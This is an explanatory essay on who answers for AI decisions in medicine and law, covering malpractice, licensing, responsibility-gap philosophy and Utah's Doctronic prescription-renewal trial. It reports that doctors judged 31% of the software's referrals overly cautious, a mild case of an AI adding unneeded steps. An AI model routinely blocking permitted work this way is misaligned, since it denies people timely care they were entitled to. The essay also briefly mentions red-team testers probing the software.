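# Accountability for AI decisions in medicine and law, and the slow adoption of autonomous systems

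## How doctors and lawyers answer for their decisions

Artificial intelligence (AI) now contributes to decisions that doctors and lawyers used to make alone. Software reads scans, recommends drugs and drafts court filings. Much of this software is assistive, meaning that it advises a person who makes the decision. An autonomous system's output takes effect without a person approving each case. If an assistive system errs, the patient or client can still hold the professional who took its advice accountable. With an autonomous system there may be no such person, and hospitals, insurers, courts and legislatures have not settled who should be accountable instead.

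Doctors answer for their mistakes through licences, disciplinary hearings, lawsuits and insurance, all of which developed around human professionals. In November 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA), the largest physicians' group in the United States, called for federal and state laws to protect doctors from liability when AI products injure patients. Bettelheim and Owens (2026), in *Docs want legal shield from AI errors*, report that the question of who is liable has become more urgent as autonomous AI takes on important medical tasks with less direct oversight.

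### What accountability requires

*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the Dutch public administration scholar Mark Bovens, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which can ask questions and judge the answers, and the actor may then face consequences. This meaning is narrower than the everyday one, in which "accountable" can mean little more than well behaved, and one can check whether it applies. Bovens was writing about European governance, but the definition also fits doctors. After a medical error, a disciplinary tribunal questions the physician and tries to establish how far that physician's own work met professional standards.

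The consequences can be informal, such as a ruined reputation, and need not follow in every case, but they must be possible. Bovens argues that without that possibility, the actor is only supplying information. He also rejects transparency as a substitute for accountability, since published information may never reach anyone whose job is to examine it. A program that prints reasons beside each recommendation is therefore transparent at best. No tribunal can summon it, and a fine or suspension would have no effect on it. The company that sells the program can be held accountable, because Bovens counts organisations as actors and most Western countries accept corporate liability in civil, administrative and even criminal law.

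A person can cause harm without doing anything wrong. *The Anatomy of a Malpractice Lawsuit* (Attaluri, Wirth and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a patient who suffers malignant hyperthermia, a rare and dangerous reaction, during a breast reduction. The operation is a cause, because the reaction would not have happened without it. But if nothing in the patient's history pointed to the danger, the surgeon could not have foreseen it and should not be blamed. The surgeon might still have to account for the operation to a hospital committee, which could accept the explanation. Liability, a legal duty to compensate for harm, is also separate from blame. It can fall on a party that did nothing blameworthy, such as a hospital that must pay for an employed nurse's mistake.

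### Discipline, lawsuits and insurance

A doctor or lawyer needs a licence before advising anyone, and the authorities that grant licences can also take them away. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice*, an article in the McGill Law Journal, describes licensing as a check on competence and discipline as a threat that keeps professionals to the standard afterwards. At one meeting in March 2026, the Texas Medical Board disciplined 19 doctors and published their names and licence numbers. Nine of the orders concerned the standard of care, or what a reasonably competent professional would have done. The North Carolina Medical Board's *2025 Annual Report* records 3,938 new cases among some 65,000 licensees, the most cases the board has ever opened in a year. The main allegation in more than half of the cases was substandard care.

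Boards also take no action in many cases. Public Citizen (2011), a consumer advocacy group, studied 10,672 American doctors whose hospitals had revoked or restricted their right to practise there. State boards had taken no licensing action against 5,887 of them, or 55%. The count is old, and some of those doctors may have deserved leniency. Still, it is a reason not to measure AI against a standard of human accountability that patients do not get.

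A patient who wants compensation has to sue, usually for malpractice, which is professional negligence that harms a patient or client. According to LSU Law Center's *Medical Malpractice Claims*, a patient suing in the US must prove four things: the doctor owed her a duty, which normally begins when he takes her on as a patient; he breached it by falling below the standard of care; the breach injured her; and the injury caused real damage. A bad outcome alone is not enough, nor is a mistake that did not affect the outcome. She must prove her claim to a probability above 50%.

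Most of the argument tends to be about breach. In the United States each side hires its own medical experts and a lay jury often chooses between them, whereas German courts appoint independent experts whose opinion frequently decides the case, according to *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. Courts usually judge a doctor by what other doctors do, but they can override that standard. Attaluri and colleagues recount *Helling v. Carey*, in which a patient lost her sight to glaucoma. Her ophthalmologist had not measured the pressure in her eyes because the disease was so rare in people under 40 that the profession did not test them for it. The Washington State Supreme Court held that he should have done the test anyway, since it was cheap and harmless. A lawyer could one day make the same argument against a doctor who declined a cheap second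 reading by software.

A lawsuit also requires a doctor to explain their decisions. Before trial, the two sides exchange documents, normally including the entire medical record, and put written questions to each other. The doctor then answers the other side's questions under oath in a deposition. This process nearly meets Bovens's full definition of accountability, but most suits settle, so the forum often never reaches a judgement.

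Insurance has much to do with that. The insurer usually hires the doctor's lawyer, and the parties may settle because a trial would cost more. Insurance means there is money to pay the patient, but it protects the doctor only in part. An organisation that pays a claim on behalf of a named practitioner must report the payment to the National Practitioner Data Bank, a federal register that hospitals can consult when a doctor applies for a job. Attaluri and colleagues note that a payment is weak evidence of malpractice, given the incentive to settle. They also describe a loophole called the "corporate shield", under which a payment made on behalf of the institution and not the individual does not have to be reported.

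Lawyers answer for their decisions in much the same ways as doctors. They can lose their licences, and a client who sues must prove the same elements as a patient, though proving causation often means proving that a competent lawyer would have won the original case. Both professions also owe fiduciary duties, which are duties of loyalty and care towards someone who has to trust them. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* attributes these duties to the fact that clients and patients need advice they lack the expertise to produce themselves. Unlike doctors, litigators also answer to a judge, who reads the filings and can penalise whoever signed them.

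Product liability, a maker's liability for harm caused by a defective product, depends on the condition of the thing sold rather than on people's conduct. Since the 1960s, US law has made sellers liable for dangerously defective products even if they took all possible care and had no contract with the injured person. The defect may be in the design, a manufacturing error or a missing warning. For designs, courts ask either whether the product was more dangerous than a consumer would expect or whether its risks outweighed its usefulness. An injured person can therefore win compensation without learning who, if anyone, made the wrong choice. US courts have mostly been reluctant to apply these rules to healthcare software, reasoning that the software only advises and a doctor decides. That reasoning does not apply to an autonomous system, so courts may be more willing to hold its maker liable.

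### One missed tumour, four arrangements

In an invented case, a woman of 58 has a chest X-ray for a persistent cough. A small tumour is visible on the film, but the report she receives says her lungs are clear. Fourteen months later another hospital finds the cancer, which has spread, and she wants to know who told her she was well.

If a radiologist reading a film alone fails to diagnose a tumour, the patient can identify him, complain to the board that licensed him, and sue him. If she sues, he will have to say under oath what he saw and why he dismissed it, and other radiologists will testify on whether a competent colleague would have caught the tumour. If he is an employee, the hospital is also liable for his negligence. She may still lose, because some tumours are easy to miss, but she will have heard the radiologist explain his decision.

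With an assistive system, the software marks the film as normal, and the radiologist looks at it, agrees and signs. He may have looked less carefully than he would have alone because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output when other evidence shows it is wrong. The patient can still sue him, because his duty to her has not changed. He can explain why he agreed with the software, but probably not why it missed the tumour. She can also sue the hospital for choosing or testing the product carelessly, and the maker, though courts are reluctant to hold makers liable for software that advises.

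Doctors object to this arrangement because it can leave them answering for a product they did not build. In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the US licensing boards, adopted a policy on AI, *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. A month later Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the AMA, complained that it would make the physician solely liable for harm from these tools. He wanted responsibility placed on whoever is best positioned to mitigate the harm, Law360 reported. The AMA released its own framework in October 2026. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework divides responsibility among physicians, developers and health systems, and targets vendors' indemnification clauses. In an indemnification clause, one party to a contract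 agrees to cover another's losses from legal claims. A vendor can use one to pass the cost of its product's errors to the hospital that bought it, whatever a court decides about fault.

In the third arrangement, the system is autonomous and sends out its own report whenever it classes a film as clear. A radiologist later reads a random 5% of those films. Suppose the system clears 40,000 films a year and misses a visible tumour in one of every 500. It will miss 80 tumours, and the sample will contain about four of them. The patient's film was not in the sample. She can name the radiologist who runs the review, the hospital and the maker, but none of them looked at her X-ray. The radiologist answers for the review policy, including whether 5% was enough and what he did about the four errors he saw.

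A negligence claim against that policy would be hard to win. If a careful hospital would have re-read 20% of the films, the chance of anyone looking at hers would have been only one in five, and she has to show that the breach more likely than not made the difference. (Some US states soften this rule by compensating patients for a lost chance.) Her better argument is that four misses in the sample should have led the hospital to withdraw the system before her appointment, and she needs the records of the review to make it. Insurance may also be a problem. Attaluri and colleagues point out that professional liability cover protects a physician as a provider of care, not as the director of a facility, and supervising a machine's output from a distance looks more like directing a facility.

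In the final case, no doctor reviews the system's reading, so the patient can sue only organisations, namely the hospital and the maker. She can argue that the hospital was careless to use the system in this way and that the maker's product was defective. One missed tumour will not prove a defect, however, since good radiologists miss tumours too. Her lawyers would have to show something wrong with the design or the warnings, for instance that the developers used training data with few patients like her and did not tell buyers. Any settlement would be on behalf of a company, so no doctor's name would go into the data bank.

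The licensing system offers little help here. *Governing A.I.'s Professional Advice* concludes that an advance licence could work for AI that advises without supervision, but that discipline would work poorly because the threat of sanctions is unlikely to change how a machine-learning system behaves. The American Medical Association (AMA) opposes even the licence, and states in *Who can be licensed as a physician?* that AI cannot be licensed as one. A resolution put to the AMA in 2026 went further and asked for model legislation to stop the Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB) from enabling independent licences for AI "providers". The boards are still deciding what to do. In May 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup to draft recommendations on AI in medical practice, especially tools that work with limited or no direct supervision by a physician.

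The maker can still be held to account in the last arrangement. A court can make its engineers and managers testify, and a regulator can take the product off the market. The maker can also correct the fault in every copy at once, which no board can do with the members of a profession. Bovens observes that holding the organisation to account spares a forum from working out which individual did what. But he thinks individual accountability is morally more adequate, because it judges people on what they contributed. No individual contributed a judgement on her film. Some philosophers see a responsibility gap in such cases, meaning that a machine causes harm for which nobody can fairly be blamed, though blame seems called for.

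### A claim about slow adoption

The four arrangements suggest that autonomous systems are spreading slowly in medicine and law more because it is hard to assign responsibility for their decisions than because they lack capability. On this view, a hospital keeps a radiologist even when the software reads films as well as he does, because it needs someone who can answer for the result. If that is right, adoption should speed up when a maker or an insurer agrees to bear the liability, even if the software does not improve. The claim would be weaker if hospitals and law firms readily used autonomous systems for which nobody had agreed to answer, or still held back after somebody had. Rival explanations for the delay include poor performance outside controlled tests, regulation, payment rules, the cost of fitting software into existing work, professionals protecting their trade, and distrust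 among patients and clients. These explanations are hard to distinguish, since a hospital that doubts a system's accuracy will also be unwilling to answer for it.

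## The argument that a machine's decision can leave nobody to blame

In the last version of the missed-tumour case, no individual had judged the woman's X-ray. She could sue two organisations but had no particular person to blame. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He argued that we can fairly blame people only for what they controlled, meaning that they knew the relevant facts and were free to choose differently. In his view, neither the maker nor the operator of a machine that learns has that kind of control, so some of the harm such machines cause will be nobody's fault.

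In Matthias's account, ordinary machines do not raise the problem because the operating manual divides responsibility between the user and the manufacturer. A man who burns his house down with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, we blame the manufacturer, since candles are not supposed to explode. No manual can list everything a learning machine will do. A programmer can read through a conventional program and correct the faulty line, but a neural network stores what it has learned as a large table of numbers, and its developers can find out how it will behave only by testing it. If the machine keeps learning after it is sold, those tests go out of date, and some errors are unavoidable because it learns by trial and error.

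One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that learns the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, making him miss an important meeting. The manufacturer may be able to prove that average waiting times will approach the best possible, but it could not have predicted that wait. Another example is a program that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy samples. Its programmer has made it very unlikely to overlook a cancer, which also makes false alarms more common, and a healthy patient receives a frightening diagnosis. Matthias considers having a pathologist check each result and take responsibility for it, but replies that the program is for places that have no pathologist. That reply does not cover a city hospital, which has pathologists and would use the program to save their time.

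### Whether anyone has enough control

Matthias's condition for blame is too strict, because we often blame people for dangers they failed to foresee. Königs (2022), in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, imagines an engineer who sends out a self-driving vehicle without trying to identify the risks. She cannot predict its behaviour, and it injures bystanders. She is plainly to blame, and Königs concludes that a machine's autonomy never excuses negligence, recklessness or malice. A responsibility gap could arise only where everyone involved took proper care. He challenges those who believe in such gaps to explain when they occur and why the machine's autonomy is the reason nobody is to blame.

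Radiology offers a fairly good example of an error that leaves nobody to blame. Suppose a hospital tested its system thoroughly and the maker disclosed the error rate, but the system then clears a film on which any competent radiologist would have seen the tumour. A radiologist who missed it would have been negligent, but when the system misses it, nobody is at fault. Königs distrusts definitions that compare the machine with a human in this way, because the answer depends on what we imagine the human knew and did. In medicine the comparison is less arbitrary, since expert witnesses already testify about what a competent colleague would have seen. So the gap in responsibility seems real, but it is much narrower than Matthias suggested.

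The size of the gap also depends on what a person must foresee to be held responsible. A hospital cannot tell which tumours its system will miss, but it may know roughly how many. Matthias dismisses such figures in a footnote, arguing that a statistic is no guarantee against error. Yet people are often held responsible for statistical risks. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells will land off target, and he is responsible for the people they kill.

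The artillery comparison comes from Robert Sparrow's *Killer robots* (2007), which discusses it as a reason to blame whoever chooses to deploy a machine. In *The risks of autonomous machines*, Hindriks and Veluwenkamp (2023) deny that responsibility gaps exist. In their view, a harm is either blameless or the indirect fault of designers, manufacturers or regulators, and what matters is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable.

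Sparrow rejects the comparison with artillery for fully autonomous weapons. He argues that an army wants such a weapon because it chooses its own targets, and that the more it really chooses, the less fair it is to blame the officer. He admits that it is "somewhat mysterious" in what sense the weapon could have chosen otherwise. A program that sorts X-rays is much closer to the artillery. It has no aims of its own, and its maker can stop it learning before the sale, so tests on similar patients are a reasonable guide to its errors. The people who chose it can answer for the error rate they accepted. But if that rate was lower than the radiologists', they chose well, and it would be unfair to blame them for the tumours the program still misses.

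In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies the gap for a different reason. He describes moral responsibility as a dynamic and flexible process that can adapt to new technology. People do adapt in this way, as they did with corporate liability. Still, correcting or withdrawing a faulty system does not give the patient anyone to blame.

*Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether certain people could take responsibility for harm caused by AI simply by declaring that they do. A hospital's medical director, for example, could promise to pay compensation and answer questions. But making that promise would not help her explain why the system judged a particular X-ray normal, and if she had little power over the system, she might become a "moral crumple zone", a person who absorbs the blame for a system's failure.

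Even if some harms are nobody's fault, that may be tolerable. Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and the philosophers Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller argue that we can accept the same of AI. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, agree that some gaps are acceptable but reply that engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, whereas lawyers are still arguing about what it means for AI. They also worry that people who can legitimately escape blame will try less hard to prevent harm. Königs answers that careless people are still to blame. He is right in principle, but a patient needs a settled standard of care to prove carelessness.

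### Punishment and explanation

Sparrow's main example is an autonomous aircraft that knowingly bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. The programmers are not to blame if they warned the army of the risk, or if the aircraft's choices no longer reflect their work, just as parents are not to blame for what their children do after leaving home. The officer did not choose the target and so is not to blame either. Punishing the aircraft would make no sense unless it could suffer. Sparrow holds that a just war requires someone to be responsible for each death, so he concludes that using such weapons would be unethical.

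He concedes that human approval of every attack would avoid the problem for a time. But he expects armies to abandon it as combat becomes too fast for people, and a pilot who approves a target based on a computer's analysis already depends on a judgement she did not make. A radiologist who signs off on software's findings is in much the same position.

Sparrow's argument applies best to medicine where it concerns the bereaved. He writes that relatives are entitled to know who was responsible for a death and what that person's reasons were. The woman with the missed tumour wants this kind of explanation. Königs thinks respect for victims is a weak reason to give up a useful machine. He argues that saving even a single life matters more than expressing respect, which can be done in other ways. The monuments and minute's silence he suggests for war would not tell the relatives anything. But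 he seems right to put saving lives first, since the woman would presumably rather have had her tumour found than have heard a radiologist explain why he missed it.

John Danaher's *Robots, Law and the Retribution Gap* (2016) focuses on punishment. He cites psychological experiments in which people punish in proportion to a wrongdoer's blame, even when they claim to care more about deterrence. He argues that as robots take over more activities, they will cause more harm, and people will want to punish the robots or their makers. But a robot probably lacks the mental capacities needed to deserve punishment, and its makers may have neither intended the harm nor recklessly ignored the danger. If they were slightly at fault, each member of a large team bears only a little of the blame. Danaher calls this a retribution gap, meaning that people want to punish someone but nobody deserves it.

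A believer in retribution can reply that nobody who deserves punishment has escaped it. Danaher accepts this, but worries that people who want to punish someone and can't may, for example, find a scapegoat or lose faith in the courts. He describes a study in which people blamed a delivery robot more when it acted more independently and less when it explained what it was doing. Manufacturers could exploit these tendencies to divert blame from themselves.

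One proposed remedy is to copy the military doctrine of command responsibility and hold a company's senior managers responsible for whatever its robots do. Managers who knew this in advance would have reason to be cautious. Danaher cites the case of the Japanese general Tomoyuki Yamashita as a warning. The United States executed him for his troops' crimes in the Philippines, although communications had broken down and he allegedly did not know about the crimes.

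The retribution gap matters less in ordinary medicine than these examples suggest. Danaher reserves retributive blame for people who meant harm or were reckless or grossly negligent. A malpractice claim requires only ordinary negligence, so by his standard many patients injured by human doctors have nobody to punish either.

### What liability and insurance can supply

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that there are four gaps and that Matthias described only one, the gap in culpability, or blame. The second is in moral accountability, the everyday duty to give other people one's reasons. A doctor cannot fulfil it if her diagnosis came from a program that neither she nor its designers can explain. The third is in public accountability, the duty of officials to explain themselves to a forum, as Bovens defines it. It suffers when a government agency relies on a private supplier that will not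 disclose how its software works. The fourth is in active responsibility, the duty to prevent harm, which engineers may not recognise if they think only about a product's technical benefits. None of these gaps requires a machine that learns. Large bureaucracies have long divided decisions among so many people that no one person is clearly at fault.

Under strict liability, a defendant must pay without proof that anyone was careless. Danaher expects that strict liability, employers' liability for their staff and public insurance funds could together cover compensation. Matthias also mentions taxation and insurance as ways to share the cost of accidents. US product liability is only partly strict, because the patient must still prove a defect. A fund that paid for every tumour the system wrongly cleared would also compensate patients who could not prove a defect. If the maker had to finance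 the fund, it would have a reason to improve the system whenever that cost less than the claims. Insurance weakens this incentive unless the insurer charges more to makers whose systems perform badly.

A payment does not oblige anyone to explain, however. A no-fault fund could leave the patient with less of an explanation than a lawsuit would, because her lawyer would not need to question anyone under oath about what they knew. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci call the hope that new liability rules will be enough "legal solutionism". The maker's engineers can describe how they trained the system and which patients they tested it on, but usually not why it cleared her film. The radiologist could at least say what he thought he saw, but after fourteen months and thousands of other films, he may be reconstructing his reasons more than remembering them. Doctors also disagree about how much such reasons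 matter compared with proof of accuracy.

### Accountability against accuracy

The best-known statement that accountability should come first is a slide that people usually attribute to a 1979 IBM training course. According to the slide, a computer can never be held accountable and must therefore never make a management decision. Willison (2025), who investigated its origin in *A computer can never be held accountable*, believes that the image first appeared online in a February 2017 tweet. The person who posted it said that it came from internal IBM training in 1979, and later that a flood in 2019 had destroyed the original. An IBM archivist searched the company's collection several times without finding it, though branch offices apparently often produced material that nobody archived. The slide may well be genuine, but its date and origin rest on one person's account, so it is not good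 evidence of IBM's policy.

The company that installs a computer can be accountable for the computer's decisions, so it does not follow that nobody is to blame. Andy Masley goes further in *It's much easier to hold computers accountable than it is to hold humans accountable*. He argues that punishment is only a clumsy way to improve behaviour, and that a company can monitor its machines constantly and reprogram them all, which would be monstrous to do to people. One of his readers replied that a human driver who explains an accident is at least drawing on thoughts they had, while an AI's explanation could be a plausible story unconnected to its computation. Masley's argument is strong when the aim is to prevent further errors, but much weaker when someone wants to know why an error happened.

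Accountability in medicine helps to prevent and explain errors, helps victims to obtain compensation, and gives people a reason to accept decisions that go against them. Anyone who ranks it above accuracy has to show that these benefits outweigh the injuries a more accurate system would prevent. Danaher raises the same difficulty about command responsibility, which might delay self-driving cars that would save lives.

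Suppose that a group of hospitals takes 100,000 chest X-rays a year, of which 1,000 show a tumour. Its radiologists miss 200 of the tumours. In a careful trial an autonomous system misses 120 and raises no more false alarms. If earlier treatment would save one in four of the patients concerned, keeping the radiologists costs 20 lives a year. Deterrence cannot make up the difference, because the radiologists miss 200 tumours even with the threat of lawsuits and discipline. Compensation is no obstacle if the maker pays for the system's misses. But the totals conceal a problem:

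| Patients | Tumours | Missed by radiologists | Missed by the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| With earlier lung surgery | 100 | 20 | 50 |
| All others | 900 | 180 | 70 |
| Total | 1,000 | 200 | 120 |

The system is better overall but much worse for patients who have had lung surgery, perhaps because its developers trained it on few such films. Those patients can fairly object that the hospitals have raised their risk of a missed tumour from one in five to one in two to benefit others. Simpson and Müller's own test for acceptable risk would support them, since it requires society to minimise the risk to each person as well as the total. If somebody at the hospitals has a duty to examine and justify the misses, she should find the pattern and send these patients' films to radiologists. Missed tumours then fall to 90, fewer than either the radiologists or the system would miss alone.

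In this example, it would be wrong to keep a radiologist reading every film just so that someone can answer for each reading, and equally wrong to install the system with nobody answerable for the choice to use it or for noticing when it fails. The case for the system also depends on the size and quality of the evidence. If it had found five more tumours than the radiologists instead of 80, or if the only figures came from the vendor, the hospitals could not be confident that using it sooner would save any lives.

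Legal decisions are harder to treat in this way because their errors often cannot be counted. A later scan can show whether a film was misread, but there is often no way to establish what the right prison sentence was. A defendant has grounds to accept a sentence partly because the judge had to explain it and a higher court could overturn it. A system that predicted judges' sentences perfectly would not provide that explanation or chance of appeal.

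Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, argues that some responsibility gaps are welcome. Some moral choices are tragic because no option satisfies every serious claim, and making them is a burden. A doctor with two dying patients and one ventilator might be glad to leave the choice to a machine. That relief has value, but someone must still choose the rule the machine applies, and the families may want to question that person. The argument also has little bearing on the missed tumour, where there was a right answer and the system got it wrong.

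In practice, American healthcare has mostly kept people in charge. For *The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now*, Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 developers, clinicians and researchers between August and December 2025 about "agentic" AI, which vendors promote as able to act on its own. They found that these systems worked under near-total human oversight. Safety, regulation and liability all contributed to this, so it is unclear from the interviews whether hospitals would relax the oversight if somebody else accepted the liability.

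## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Utah is trying to gradually withdraw the kind of human oversight that those interviews described. In January 2026 the state announced that software from Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot and sells video visits with doctors, would renew prescriptions for Utah residents. At first a doctor approves every renewal. If the results are good enough, the software will later send renewals to pharmacies on its own. Before the trial began, Doctronic and the state had to put in writing who would be accountable for the software's decisions, and they left part of that undecided.

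The trial is part of a regulatory sandbox, a programme that suspends specific rules for supervised trials. Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run it. According to the National Law Review, earlier entrants included a mental health app for schools to offer to teenagers and a tool that helps diagnose dental conditions.

### The terms of the agreement

Despite its title, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) is a contract that Doctronic, the AI office and the state's Division of Professional Licensing signed in October 2025. It lasts twelve months and can be extended once, by up to a year.

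A company that authorised prescriptions without a licence would normally break the law. In Schedule A, the Division promises not to act against Doctronic for this as long as the company keeps to the agreement. If the software follows the agreed steps, the Division also treats it as meeting several duties of a telehealth provider, such as documenting the patient's history. The waiver covers only renewals of about 190 listed drugs, not Doctronic's other services.

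Under Schedule A, the Division will also not discipline a prescriber named on a renewal for relying on the software, provided that the prescriber only lends their name and has no direct contact with the patient or another health care provider. This is fair to the prescriber, who has made no decision. But a patient could receive a drug under the name of a doctor who knows nothing about them, and the Division would not ask that doctor to explain the renewal. The condition also discourages prescribers from checking anything with the patient, because a prescriber who phoned to do so would lose the protection.

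Utah also exempted Doctronic's software from the rule that telehealth providers must keep medical records and make them available to patients. In Schedule B, the company's own proposal, Doctronic promises to log every decision point so that reviewers can trace the software's reasoning. The logs should therefore exist, and the state can ask for them. To get them, a patient would have to rely on federal privacy law, which the agreement leaves in force, or demand them in a lawsuit.

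Patients can still sue, because the agreement preserves the legal remedies of anyone the software harms. The Division is the only public body that gives up any of its powers. An indemnification clause requires Doctronic to cover the AI office and the Division for claims arising from the trial. By contrast, in the contracts that worry the AMA, the hospital covers the vendor. Doctronic's indemnity does not help an injured patient, who would also struggle to sue a named prescriber who never took them on as a patient. It is unclear whether the company owes the patient a duty of care instead. Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, says in Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026) that courts have not settled this, mostly because the question has not come before them.

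For the first months of the trial, Doctronic's own terms of service contradicted the promise that patients kept their remedies. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), dated 6 May, found that the terms denied any liability for malpractice and any doctor–patient relationship. They also capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary of the trial, puts the price of a renewal at $4, so a patient who paid only for renewals would have needed more than 50 in six months to raise the cap. The office asked Doctronic to delete the malpractice waiver and drop the cap for renewals. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, slides for the state medical board, later listed clearer liability terms among the improvements to the trial. A court might have refused to enforce the old terms, but an injured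 patient who read them could easily have concluded that seeing a lawyer was pointless.

The agreement does not require malpractice insurance. Doctronic must have enough financial resources to use the technology responsibly, but no clause sets an amount. According to Marketplace, the company says it has a first-of-its-kind AI malpractice policy. If so, an insurer has agreed to bear some of the liability for software that may soon act alone. But Doctronic could let the policy lapse without breaking the agreement. A lapse could leave earlier injuries uninsured, because many malpractice policies pay only for claims made while they are in force, and a patient may not sue until long after the injury.

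Every month Doctronic must report how many renewals the software accepted and denied, how many of each a doctor reviewed, and how often the doctor agreed. It must also pass on complaints, its doctors' observations and a random sample of cases with the names removed. The state can end the agreement at any time for any reason, which is more power than a licensing board has over a doctor. The company is accountable by Bovens's definition, because it must explain itself to an office that can shut the trial down. However, the office gets most of its facts from Doctronic. The company must report any harmful outcome "of which Participant becomes aware", but it may never hear about a patient who collapses at home.

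### A renewal, step by step

Suppose a 70-year-old man takes apixaban, which prevents blood clots but can cause bleeding, and his prescription has run out. Doctronic first tells him that he is dealing with AI, how it will use his data and how to complain to the state. He proves his identity through an outside verification company and photographs his pill bottle. The software reads the label, checks that the name on it is his and looks up his prescriptions on Surescripts, a national prescription network. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a clinician.

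Next the software asks what dose he takes, what the drug is for and whether it is working. It also asks about side effects, other drugs, allergies, symptoms, and recent illnesses and laboratory tests. It compares his answers with clinical guidelines and, if renewal seems appropriate, approves a supply for 30, 60 or 90 days. If the case is complicated or he asks for a person, a doctor takes over. The pharmacist can see that the renewal came from AI and can refer it to Doctronic's doctors. The software is not allowed to start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances.

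Whether the renewal is safe depends largely on what the man knows about his own health. His doctor's records might show that his kidneys are failing, which could make his usual dose dangerous. But the Surescripts data would show only which drugs he had collected.

The agreement divides the trial into three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month. But both Dinsmore and JD Supra's *Testing the Boundaries of Artificial Intelligence in Care Delivery* describe the first phase as 250 renewals in each class of drug. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that Doctronic will check 10% of cases in the second phase and a random sample in the third. If so, the second phase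 will be a much weaker test than the one in the agreement.

Even 250 reviews in each class would show fairly little about rare harms. If the true rate of serious harm is p, the chance of seeing none in 250 renewals is (1 − p)^250, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/250, or 1.2%. So after 250 renewals without serious harm, one can be 95% confident only that the rate is below about 1.2%, or 120 serious harms per 10,000 renewals.

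If the limit is 250 patients in total, there will be even less evidence on the riskiest drugs. Only five of the listed drugs are in the same class as apixaban. If ten of the 250 patients took one of them and none came to harm, the true rate of harm for that class could still be as high as 26%. These figures also assume that somebody would learn of any harm. In the first phase, the doctor should stop a bad renewal before the patient takes the drug, so the reviews mainly measure how often doctors disagree with the software.

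The third phase can miss rare mistakes, as can the 5% sample of X-rays in the missed-tumour case. Suppose the software issues 10,000 renewals a month and makes a serious mistake in ten of them. A 5% sample would contain none of the ten about 60% of the time, and a 10% sample would contain none about 35% of the time. Sampling would soon reveal a common fault but could take months to reveal a rare one.

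### The first five months

In May 2026, Utah published results from the trial's first five months. According to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, the software recommended renewal in 72% of cases and referred the other 28% to a doctor. The first doctor to review the recommended renewals agreed with 91% of them and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, about the rest. A second doctor then reviewed the disputed cases, and Fierce Healthcare reports that 97% of the recommended renewals had approval from at least one of the two doctors. Doctors considered 31% of the referrals overly cautious.

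For every 100 requests, the software recommended 72 renewals, and the first doctor questioned six or seven of them. In about two of those cases, neither doctor was satisfied. The software also referred about nine patients to a doctor unnecessarily.

The 97% figure overstates how often doctors agreed with the software, because the second doctor saw only cases in which the first had disagreed with it. A second opinion could therefore raise the rate of agreement but never lower it. A second doctor who also reviewed the cases in which the first had agreed would presumably have questioned some of them. The state's slides include a better comparison, which found that doctors agreed with the software about as often as they agreed with each other. But the doctors were judging the information that the software had collected. If it failed to ask about a recent fall, both doctors could approve the renewal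 without knowing that anything was missing.

The reviewers were also Doctronic's own doctors, who had a commercial reason to agree with the AI, and automation bias may have made them more likely to do so. Fierce Healthcare adds that the sample was small. The state has since begun an independent evaluation.

Other early evidence is mildly reassuring. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a public status page, reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the trial. Doctronic had rated the risk in its disagreements with doctors as minor to moderate at worst. Outside testers who tried to trick the software found possible weaknesses, but the office thought these were unlikely to harm ordinary users. The office did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

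Doctronic's proposal also cites a study of 500 urgent-care visits in which the software's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. Doctronic's founders co-wrote the study, and treating urgent-care patients is a different task from monitoring a long-term drug.

Adam Oskowitz, one of the founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company could "tune the system" to approve more renewals. That would spare some patients an unnecessary appointment. It would probably also approve some renewals that a doctor should have reviewed, and the published agreement rates would no longer describe the software in use. Mello has warned of a similar problem she calls "scope creep", in which a vendor may be able to change an AI system significantly after a customer has accepted it, without the same scrutiny.

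### The medical board and the FDA

Doctors objected to the trial from the start. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without appropriate physician oversight put patients at risk. In a letter dated 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called on the state to suspend the trial immediately. The board complained that it learned of the agreement only after the system went live. It also argued that a renewal is a clinical decision, because someone must check for side effects and new drug interactions and ask whether the drug still works. Without that check, a patient may spend years on a drug that no longer suits them.

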